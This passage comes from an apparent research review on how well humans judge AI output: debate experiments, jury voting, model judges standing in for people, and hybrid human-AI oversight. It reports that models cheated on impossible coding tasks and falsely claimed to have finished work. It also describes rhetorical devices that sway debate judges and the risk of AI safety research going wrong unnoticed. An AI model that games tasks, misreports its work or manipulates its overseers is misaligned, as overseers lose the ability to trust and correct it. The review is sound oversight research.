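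The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently of one another. If all 51 people rely on the same summary and it is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

### Human error as an input to a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues ask how a person can safely accept an AI's claim when they could not have produced the argument for it. In their main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Each passed check counts as evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold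 fixed in advance.

How much evidence each passed check adds depends on *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c*, the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes the person's check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The organiser multiplies these bounds, one for each passed check, until the product is below the organiser's limit on the risk of accepting a false claim.

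Human error also makes it harder to accept a true claim. The guarantee for a true claim requires the person to get every check right, so with *n* checks it is *c*ⁿ, assuming that the AI always supplies adequate evidence. The table applies these formulas to checks that catch a false claim half the time, with a tolerated risk of 5 per cent.

| Chance that the person carries out a check correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
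|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 80% | 6 | 26% |

These are minimum guarantees, and people might accept true claims more often in practice. But if a person gets one check in ten wrong, there is little guarantee that a true claim will be accepted. For a schedule with 100 requirements, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the same person would need more than 300 passed checks, but they allow only 20.

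The method can't guarantee anything without a human error rate, and Zhang and colleagues say that the rates for human reviewers "remain to be measured". An average success rate would not be enough, because the bound on errors has to hold at every point in the exchange, even against an AI that gives accurate evidence in the most confusing form it can find. No experiment can try every such strategy, so experiments could more easily show that a proposed bound is wrong than that it is right.

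Designers could also use measurements to decide how to divide up the work. In an example with assumed difficulties, Zhang and colleagues compare one complete check of a matrix multiplication with five smaller checks. The complete check could let through a false result up to 6.2 per cent of the time, above their 5 per cent limit, while the five smaller checks keep the risk to 3.3 per cent. But if the complete check is half as demanding as they assumed, its risk falls to 3.4 per cent and it also meets the limit. To know which method is better, a designer has to measure how hard each one is for people.

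The paper's simulations had no human participants, but they show how much a judge's reliability can vary with the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On one set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67 per cent of the correct initial answers without change and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct ones and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. An error rate measured on the science questions would have been a badly misleading estimate for the harder test.

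Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to claims that are definitely true or false, so it covers the schedule and the proof but not the job advice. Formal work on debate, by contrast, often treats people's answers to the basic questions as correct by definition. That assumption suits a question about what somebody wants better than one about whether two sessions overlap.

### Why AI research errors may collect where reviewers miss them

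*Automated alignment is harder than you think* applies the argument to the safety report. It examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps research the safety of the next. The research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

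Human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, but not all. People can't state exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but they do it reliably. Judging what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a much more capable one is harder, and experts often disagree. Research on human judges could help sort tasks into these groups, which would show developers where they can trust human judgement.

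Training on human approval then makes the flaws matter more. Suppose a research agent makes 100 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time, and 100 subtle ones, which they catch 10 per cent of the time. If training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, 10 obvious and 90 subtle mistakes remain. The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers would catch only 18 per cent of them, down from 50 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer's record on ordinary research could be a poor guide to how well the same reviewer checks a trained agent's work.

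The paper gives other reasons to expect trouble. Agents could produce more work than people can review carefully, and their later arguments might use concepts that people cannot follow. Mistakes may also be correlated, because the agents share training data and the reviewers share biases. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave and the only risk is that the theory is false.

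A reviewer could check every paper carefully and still miss this, because the fault lies in how the papers are combined. *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, which Pfau co-wrote, describes such shared errors as a more serious obstacle to automated alignment research than models having poor research taste on average.

Science has recovered from shared errors before. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. The paper replies that alignment researchers may not get a second chance, because they might discover a shared error only after a laboratory has deployed a dangerous system.

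This is a prediction about future systems, and the evidence from current ones is mixed. The paper cites results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 per cent of samples. It also acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. These figures show that models make misleading claims, but not that the claims are becoming harder for people to catch. To test that, researchers would have to give reviewers work from models at successive stages of training and measure how many planted or known errors the reviewers find.

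The arguments for studying human judges also come from a small group of people. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2019 call for social scientists, the paper on automated alignment and *AI alignment is a human problem*. According to Reed (2026), he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation he co-founded. The arguments may still be right, but their agreement should count for less than if separate groups had reached the same view.

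### Objections

#### People may not know what they preferred

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice is swapped for the response they rejected. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the 20 pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant, after choosing between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

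People can have a preference and still fail to notice when their chosen response is swapped for another. Defending a choice they never made therefore doesn't by itself show that their preferences are too flimsy to serve as a standard. In 34.5 per cent of the swaps, participants raised no objection but gave an explanation that matched their original choice. The explanation matched the swapped response in 21 per cent, and most of the others were too vague to trace to either response. AI models sorted most of the explanations, so these proportions are less certain than they look.

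The test was also harder than ordinary rating in one respect, because participants saw only one response on the second page, with no label, and had to notice the swap from memory. Rating platforms don't normally swap people's answers, so the 91 per cent of swaps that went unnoticed is not an estimate of how many RLHF labels are wrong. It does suggest that raters hold many of these preferences weakly. Participants' original choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56 per cent of the time.

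Replacing the raters with AI judges would not clearly solve the problem. Wu falsely told fifteen models that they had chosen the opposite response. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. When the models' earlier reasoning was hidden, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the mistake 52 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent, though six models still caught nearly every swap. Among the thirteen models with clean results under pressure, the median model abandoned its choice 91 per cent of the time when simply told to reconsider. Newer models have replaced many of those in the study and may do better.

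Unstable labels can also be hard to spot afterwards. When Wu reversed 10 per cent of the labels used to train a small reward model, the model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing labels on close pairs did much more damage than reversing the same number on clear ones, and raters' preferences are likely to be weakest on close pairs. The experiment is therefore a reason to study how to ask people for their preferences, for example by having them state their criteria before they choose, but it does not give developers another source for what people value.

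#### It looks circular to call people both the standard and unreliable

Human judgement can be wrong even when it has the final say, although calling it the standard seems to rule this out. On factual questions, the standard is the facts themselves, so an organiser who misreads a timetable is wrong about the timetable. The decision to accept a system does rest on human judgement, but it can be mistaken and still stand. A regulator's approval can be both valid and unwise, just as a football referee's decision stands even when a replay shows that it was mistaken.

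Judgements about values are harder to check, because no independent record gives the right answer. The usual reply is that the standard is what a person would judge with enough time and information and without pressure, and that a quick verdict can fall short of it. Researchers can compare a person's quick verdict with the same person's considered one. For research tasks, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests two kinds of material with known answers. The first is tasks that are hard for laypeople but easy for experts, who can provide the ground truth. The second is tasks from research projects that finished after the AI's training data ends, where the results are known.

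This reply fails when no expert can answer the question, as may happen with the most capable systems. Even then, researchers can use inconsistency to find a minimum error rate. Suppose reviewers read the same safety reports with the evidence in two different orders, and the order changes their verdict on 20 per cent of them. If each report has one correct verdict, at least one of the two verdicts on each of those reports must be wrong. The reviewers' average error rate is therefore at least 10 per cent, even if nobody knows which verdicts are wrong. But reviewers who never change their verdicts could still be wrong every time, so consistency alone can't show that they are reliable.

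#### Being the standard does not make a study useful

Even if people have the last word on AI, it doesn't follow that a funder should pay to study how they judge it. A court has the last word on the law, but surveying judges is not always the best way to improve the law. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that choosing and training better judges, designing better interfaces and having people deliberate in a structured way will probably not improve human judgement enough, because it has basic limits.

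A study is useful if its result would change what somebody does. A laboratory could use a measured value of *c* to work out how many checks a review needs, or to learn that no practical number would be enough. Finding that people misread a particular kind of question could lead a designer of *M* to stop asking it. If the laboratory would build the same system whatever the experiment found, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

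The three claims also need different studies. The claim about facts needs tests with known answers, preferably on material from AI systems trained to persuade. The claim about values needs research on how to ask people what they want, but no experiment can decide how to weigh one group's wishes against another's. Safety approvals are made by a few senior people with access to expert advice, so results from paid strangers working alone may not apply to them. Experiments with juries can still test whether discussion helps a group decide.

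## What recent experiments with human judges found, and whether model judges could replace them

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from language models. Models are appealing as experimental subjects because researchers can collect so many more verdicts from them. If models judged as people do, researchers could test models to find out where people go wrong, and most studies with human participants would be unnecessary.

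A model could replace people as supervisors or as subjects in experiments on human judgement. A supervisor should be as accurate as possible, but a subject should make the mistakes that people make, on the same questions and under the same conditions. A model that answered every question correctly would be an ideal supervisor, but experiments on it wouldn't show how people judge.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether debate helps judges. In Carro and colleagues' account, Alicia Parrish's team found in 2022 that short debates did not help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. Julian Michael's team found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan's team found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges in the same setting. When the debaters had no hidden text, the 2024 Google DeepMind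 study found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

People usually come to a question with some belief about it, and a debater may be able to exploit that belief. Carro and colleagues therefore recorded what each judge believed before the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten developments such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and quantum computers. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided supersonic travel was not viable.

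Each participant first chose between two general statements, in this case about whether anyone had developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each writing three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. The researchers told the debaters to keep to a consistent story, so the one with the false statement denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, while its opponent described Concorde's commercial flights. Participants had to decide without looking anything up.

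About half the judges in each condition started with the right general belief and half with the wrong one. This let the researchers count both how many mistaken judges a debate corrected and how many correct judges it misled.

Of the 92 people who answered about the same statements before and after judging a debate, 38 (41.3 per cent) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6 per cent) chose it afterwards. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is .028, so a shift this large would be unusual if debate had no effect. Among another 80 people, who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

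This is evidence that debate helps people, but not that people judge debates well. With 92 judges, a score of 57.6 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47 to 67 per cent, a range that includes guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. It finished nine points above, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. The contrast between the debate group's gain and the consultancy group's slight loss is harder to attribute to chance.

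People who began with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20 to 44 per cent correct, but were still wrong more often than right after reading the debate. Those who began with the right belief improved from 62 to 70 per cent. Neither change is statistically significant on its own.

In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as people who were asked about the debated statement itself. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that corrected beliefs carry over to related questions, but the sample is too small to show that, because the real difference between the two conditions could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

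Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who judged alone with those who later discussed the debate in groups, and found that 61 per cent of their verdicts were correct. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, 75 per cent were correct. A developer who kept only these confident verdicts would have to discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

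The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them. At least one general statement, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, is open to dispute. Someone might deny it because surgeons cannot yet transplant a printed heart, and the study would class that person as having a false belief. The wording affects how the study sorted people, not how it scored them.

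An earlier experiment on a more heated subject found a similar benefit. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates, and asked them to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could cite scientific sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 consultancies.

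Consultancy did the most harm to judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent. When these judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for a false one, they kept the right answer only 40 per cent of the time. Sceptics became more accurate under both consultancy and debate, and debate's lead of about five points among them could be due to chance.

Both experiments found that debate beats a lone adviser, and because they used different topics, models and rules, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. However, Rahman and colleagues' 896 sessions came from only 68 people, and neither study used debaters trained to win over human judges.

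### Rhetoric in a detective story

A debater trained against human judges would learn which ways of arguing win, whether or not they help judges find the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested four techniques that might sway judges this way by writing them into debates about detective stories with known culprits.

In one story, a school's star quarterback has vanished. His mother claims she found his packed lunch still on the kitchen counter, but the narrator has already seen it in his locker. The mother has locked him in a basement room to keep him from playing. One AI debater accuses her, and the other argues that the boy staged his disappearance. Both debaters know the whole story, while the judge sees only the six speeches. The researchers' false suspect in each story was the innocent character whom readers on a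 puzzle website had most often thought guilty.

In each manipulated debate, Liu and colleagues used one device in one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The devices were anchoring (placing favourable information so that it frames what follows), logical fallacies, jargon and length. Each device went to the truthful side in some debates and the false side in others, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of the truth. There were 4 plain debates and 64 manipulated ones, and each of 369 people judged one debate.

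People sided with the first speaker 67 per cent of the time when that speaker used a device, and 50 per cent of the time when the second speaker used one. Half of that gap is the average advantage a device gave to its user. Using a statistical model, Liu and colleagues estimated the advantage at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59 in 100 by using a device.

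The estimates for single devices range from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None is statistically significant, because each is based on only a fraction of the judges, so a designer can't use the study to decide which device to guard against first. The long speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may come from that reason rather than from length.

Liu and colleagues tested every manipulated debate on six language models before showing it to people. They kept a debate only if the device moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none away, and otherwise regenerated it. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates that had already worked on a model. A device chosen without such a test might have a smaller effect, while a debater in training might have a larger one because it could search far longer for winning arguments.

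Debates that moved models also moved people, but this doesn't show that models and people share weaknesses, because nobody gave people the debates that had failed to move models. If those debates would have moved people just as much, the models' reactions were no help in predicting those of human judges.

The order of speaking seemed to matter more than the truth. First speakers won 63 per cent of verdicts when they were right and 59 per cent when they were wrong. Being right helped so little partly because the researchers had picked false suspects who mislead readers. They also never ran the same story in both orders, and with only four stories, the first speakers may have had the easier case in some of them.

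Noticing a device may have helped some participants resist it. After giving their verdicts, 88 people correctly named the side that had used a device. They had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But the researchers asked only after the verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it manipulative.

People who cited physical evidence, such as the packed lunch in the locker, to explain their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who cited motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to physical evidence. This might help with detective stories, which authors often build around a revealing object, but a report on whether a model is safe may contain nothing comparable.

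### Juries of judges

A dishonest debater who has found one judge's blind spot may not fool a second judge. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at the University of Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) proposed "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate. Voudouris added that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that pooling verdicts from jurors who share a bias can amplify the error, as the arithmetic of majority votes implies.

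Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 participants, after the fact, into 72 juries of three people who had read the same debate, then counting each jury's votes. The majority was right in 31 juries before the debate and in 45 (62.5 per cent) afterwards. Giving more weight to confident jurors raised these totals to 33 and 47 (65.3 per cent), the best result in any of their human experiments (p = .028 for both methods).

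Most of that improvement comes from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the jurors, individuals were right about 59 per cent of the time after reading a debate, so voting added roughly four to seven points. Weighting votes by confidence, instead of taking a simple majority, produced the right answer in two more of the 72 groups.

The effect of a shared belief appears when one separates the juries by what most of their members believed at the start:

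| General belief before the debate | Single judges right after the debate | Three-person majority right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 83% |
| Wrong | 44% | 42% |

Voting helped the juries whose members mostly began with the right belief and had no effect on the others, which is consistent with Voudouris's warning. Each jury figure is based on only 36 groups. Developers can't pick jurors who hold the right belief when nobody knows the answer, so the best available precaution is to mix jurors who disagree.

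These jurors never spoke to one another, but Carro and colleagues also had small groups of people discuss a debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63 per cent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. About one person in ten changed their answer, and nearly equal numbers switched to the right answer and away from it.

Panels of identical models were more conformist. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, copies in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for copies in the majority. A lone dissenting copy changed its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy, and enlarging it from three copies to seven brought no reliable improvement.

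Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58 to 64 per cent, in panels of seven where the researchers mixed models from different companies and gave each model a different demographic profile. Because the researchers changed the models and the profiles together, they can't tell which change helped. A developer could use this result to design panels of models, but it is a poor guide to human juries, because people in the same study conformed less readily and did not benefit from discussion.

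### Knowing the answer and judging it

A person can look like a good supervisor without assessing the AI's work. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model or people alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered a question correctly had taken fewer conversational turns (4.5 on average) than those who answered it incorrectly (5.6), and participants did best when they had not consulted the model.

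Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations. In Bowman's other test, participants had five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time. They could not have known the answers already, and the pattern did not appear.

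An invented example shows why this strategy looks better than it is. A person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, and a model gets 65 per cent right, both among those 40 and among the other 60. By answering the 40 and copying the model on the rest, the person scores 79. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same strategy scores 97, but the three remaining errors are all on questions the person could not answer, where a supervisor is most needed.

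In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that participants were unlikely to know. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes checking each answer online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

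The group with the list scored 73 per cent and the group without it 74 per cent. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so a participant who accepted them all without doing any research would have done at least as well. After their research, participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. One participant who could not settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

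The list may have failed because many of its points were poor. Experts who reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39 per cent of the points would lead a layperson towards the right answer. In a smaller preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, participants who read one argument for each possible answer scored 73 per cent, no better than the model's own 75 per cent. Recchia and colleagues stress that these methods were simple and that their failure is little evidence about stronger ones, such as debates with several rounds.

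More generally, they point out that the consultant used for comparison in most debate experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who trust it do badly. A real model is usually right, so judges who trust it are harder to outperform. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed judges who were only told a leading model's answer.

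Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85 per cent of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly before any debate, so a participant who copied its answers would have far outscored the people who read debates. But copying works only as long as the model is honest, and oversight is for cases in which it might not be. An experiment meant to measure judgement therefore has to include cases in which the model is confidently wrong and the judge can't know this beforehand.

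### Models with borrowed beliefs

Experiments with model judges also have trouble separating what a judge already knows from how well it judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, the five commercial models chose the true statement 85 to 93 per cent of the time before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which was not quite significant, and the other three commercial models changed little. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

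These results matter to anyone who wants to use a model as a supervisor, and they suggest testing each model separately. But the models did not simulate the starting point of the human judges, who did not know the answers. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed each model to start with either the right or the wrong general view of the topic and to revise it if the debate contained strong enough reasons.

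The planted beliefs brought Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy to about 50 per cent, close to that of people. Judged by average accuracy alone, the model would seem a fair substitute for human judges. The next table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after each procedure.

| Procedure and starting belief | People | Claude Sonnet 4 with a planted belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, right belief | 62% → 70% | 91% → 93% |
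| Debate, wrong belief | 20% → 44% | 13% → 8% |
| Consultancy, right belief | 60% → 58% | 92% → 75% |
| Consultancy, wrong belief | 38% → 34% | 11% → 21% |

People and Claude moved in opposite directions under both procedures, so a researcher who had tested only Claude would have concluded that debate entrenches mistaken judges and that a lone adviser helps correct them. People also became more confident after either procedure, while Claude became less confident. The human changes within each row are too uncertain to support a conclusion on their own. Claude's small losses in debate could be due to chance, but its changes under consultancy are not.

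Results differed for other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a planted wrong belief improved from 4 to 20 per cent after debate, which at least resembles what people did, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17 to 6 per cent. Someone using a model in place of people could therefore get either result, and would need human data to know which model was the right choice.

A planted belief also seems to work differently from a real one. The models' first answers to the specific questions matched their planted belief 87 per cent of the time, while people's matched their own general belief only 67 per cent. People hold beliefs loosely and inconsistently, whereas the models were following an instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction asked the model both to keep to a view and to give it up for good reasons, and that some of their results may reflect how each model handled that conflict.

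To imitate particular people more closely, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o their participants' age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and had it judge the same claims. These persona judges were right in 78.5 per cent of debates when the debaters knew the persona and in 77.3 per cent when they did not. The human judges scored 70.1 per cent, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8 per cent. Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges have potential for supervising advanced AI systems.

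That conclusion concerns supervision. A better measure of whether models could replace human subjects is how often a model and a person gave the same verdict on the same claim. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with people 67.9 per cent of the time without a persona and 66.1 per cent with one. Two judges who are each right most of the time will often agree because both are right, so these figures overstate how far the model shared people's mistakes.

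We can estimate how often people and the model were wrong in the same debates from the published percentages, assuming that the accuracy and agreement figures describe the same sessions. People were wrong in about 30 debates in 100. Without a persona, the model was wrong in about 14 of those 30, compared with 9 if its errors had been unrelated to theirs. With a persona, it was wrong in about 9 of the 30, compared with 6 by chance, and it also made 13 errors where people were right. The persona made the model more accurate in debates but less useful for predicting where people fail.

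Personas did bring the model closer to people under consultancy, raising agreement from 52 to 65 per cent. This suggests that a description of a person helps predict whom they will believe when only one side speaks. The result would be easier to interpret if we knew how often two people with similar beliefs agree about the same session. If they agree only 65 per cent of the time, the persona already matches a person as well as another person would.

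### What would make a model an adequate subject

To replace human judges, a model would have to get the same questions wrong as people do, and change its verdicts as they do when researchers alter the format. Claude's results show that matching people's average score is not enough. Researchers could test a model by collecting human verdicts on a set of debates, adjusting the model to predict some of them, and checking its predictions on new debates and formats. If this worked, they would need fewer human studies, but they would still need a new human sample for each new kind of task.

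Better models will not necessarily be better substitutes for human judges. The more a model knows, the fewer questions there are on which it is as ignorant as a layperson, and telling a model to pretend to know less worked poorly in Carro and colleagues' study. A model trained on records of human verdicts might do better than one told to adopt a persona, but none of these experiments tried this.

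The participants in these studies were also stand-ins for the engineers and safety researchers whose judgement matters to a laboratory. They were laypeople recruited online, and in Carro and colleagues' study each read about 600 words before judging a question with two possible answers. Engineers and safety researchers would read long records of an AI agent's work, with tools, colleagues and more time. They might resist jargon that impresses a layperson, or might trust familiar-sounding arguments too readily. Replacing the online participants with models that imitate them would make the evidence about these specialists even less direct.

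Models are already useful for preparing human experiments. Researchers can use them to find confusing questions and debates in which both sides defend the same position, and to choose among hundreds of candidate debates, as Liu and colleagues did. If people also judged a random sample of the debates the models rejected, the same experiment would measure how well models predict human reactions.

Model judges are a riskier substitute for people when researchers want to train a debater to exploit its judge. None of the experiments with people did this, although it is the situation that researchers studying human judges most need to understand. People can't give verdicts fast enough for training, so researchers would have to train the debater against a model, and it would learn to exploit that model's weaknesses, such as a preference for long critiques. To learn whether the same critiques would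 also fool people, researchers would have to show them to people.

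## Combining human and automated judges

A developer can combine people and AI models in a hybrid judge. The AI model judges most cases, because people can't read everything, and people judge a small number chosen so that their verdicts either improve the AI's verdicts or show how often the AI is wrong. A hybrid judge therefore still depends on how well people judge the cases they do read.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 records of an AI agent's work and wants to find those that contain a fault, such as a false report that a task is finished. It could combine people and AI in three ways:

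- AI assistance: a person judges each record with help from an AI, which might find the relevant passages or suggest possible faults.
- Routing: the AI judges every record, and people take over the few hundred on which it is least sure.
- An audit sample: the AI judges every record, and people also judge 1,000 or so picked at random, in order to measure how often the AI is wrong.

Assistance and routing are meant to improve the verdicts on individual records. An audit estimates how far the laboratory can rely on the AI's verdicts, without changing them.

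### Fact-checking Gemini's answers

Researchers in human–computer interaction have long studied whether people and machines can do better together than either does alone. In a December 2024 post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using assistance and routing, which they called hybridization, to oversee AI systems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports their experiments.

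The task was to check 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label was the ground truth. The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted responses and took the majority verdict. They used the share of responses that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. Separately, 475 people recruited online checked the same sentences.

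The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote among those who had rated the same sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the human vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the human vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

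That is 1.6 points better than the AI alone, or about 30 more sentences out of 1,918. The difference is statistically significant but probably inflated, because the researchers used the same sentences to choose the 62 per cent threshold and to score the result. They name this as a key limitation.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine forms of assistance, each with a different group of people. Only one significantly improved accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, and it showed people the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its verdict. They were right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for people without assistance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not stop them from following wrong verdicts.

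When the researchers combined the votes of several people who had seen the evidence, the hybrid judge's accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the team had invited people from earlier rounds back. In a later round, the accuracy of individuals working without assistance had risen to 82.7 per cent on the full set of sentences. The evidence no longer helped these practised raters, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A laboratory that adopted such a system would therefore have to keep measuring its raters' accuracy, since assistance that helps beginners may make the same people less accurate a few months later.

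### Smaller gains on other tasks

DeepMind's gain is unusual. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on how companies deploy AI agents, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies which found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Jain, who has since moved to the non-profit Sampura Research, led two further studies to test whether the approach works on more kinds of tasks.

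Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception by AI agents. Shi and colleagues used eight sets of tasks closer to safety work, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The table compares the results of routing without assistance. Each human figure is based on the majority or most common answer.

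| Tasks | AI judge | AI alone | People alone | AI and people combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Gemini 1.5 Pro, retrained | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Knowledge, long documents, deception | GPT-5-mini | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Safety-related tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% |

The gain in the second row is about four questions out of 952, and the study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. The gain in the third row is statistically significant, but it comes from one of the better combinations. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, judge and confidence measure. Even with the best routing rule for each, the hybrid was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two judges on that task.

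The results were poor even though the AI made errors that people could have corrected. If Shi and colleagues had always known whether to trust the people or Sonnet, accuracy across all their tasks would have been 78.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone. But a routing rule has to identify the AI's errors without an answer key, usually by treating low confidence as a sign of error. On the deception tasks, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In the household tasks, people correctly refused 39 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted in all five of its attempts. Because Sonnet's five answers agreed, the rule kept Sonnet's answer every time.

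Assistance often made people less useful as a check on AI. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters who saw these answers were right 20.6 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for raters who did not. A system that broke questions into smaller parts had a similar effect. The researchers did not assign raters randomly, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. But the drop fits DeepMind's finding that people follow an AI's conclusions even when those conclusions are wrong. Neither of the later studies tested the evidence-only assistance that had worked in DeepMind's study.

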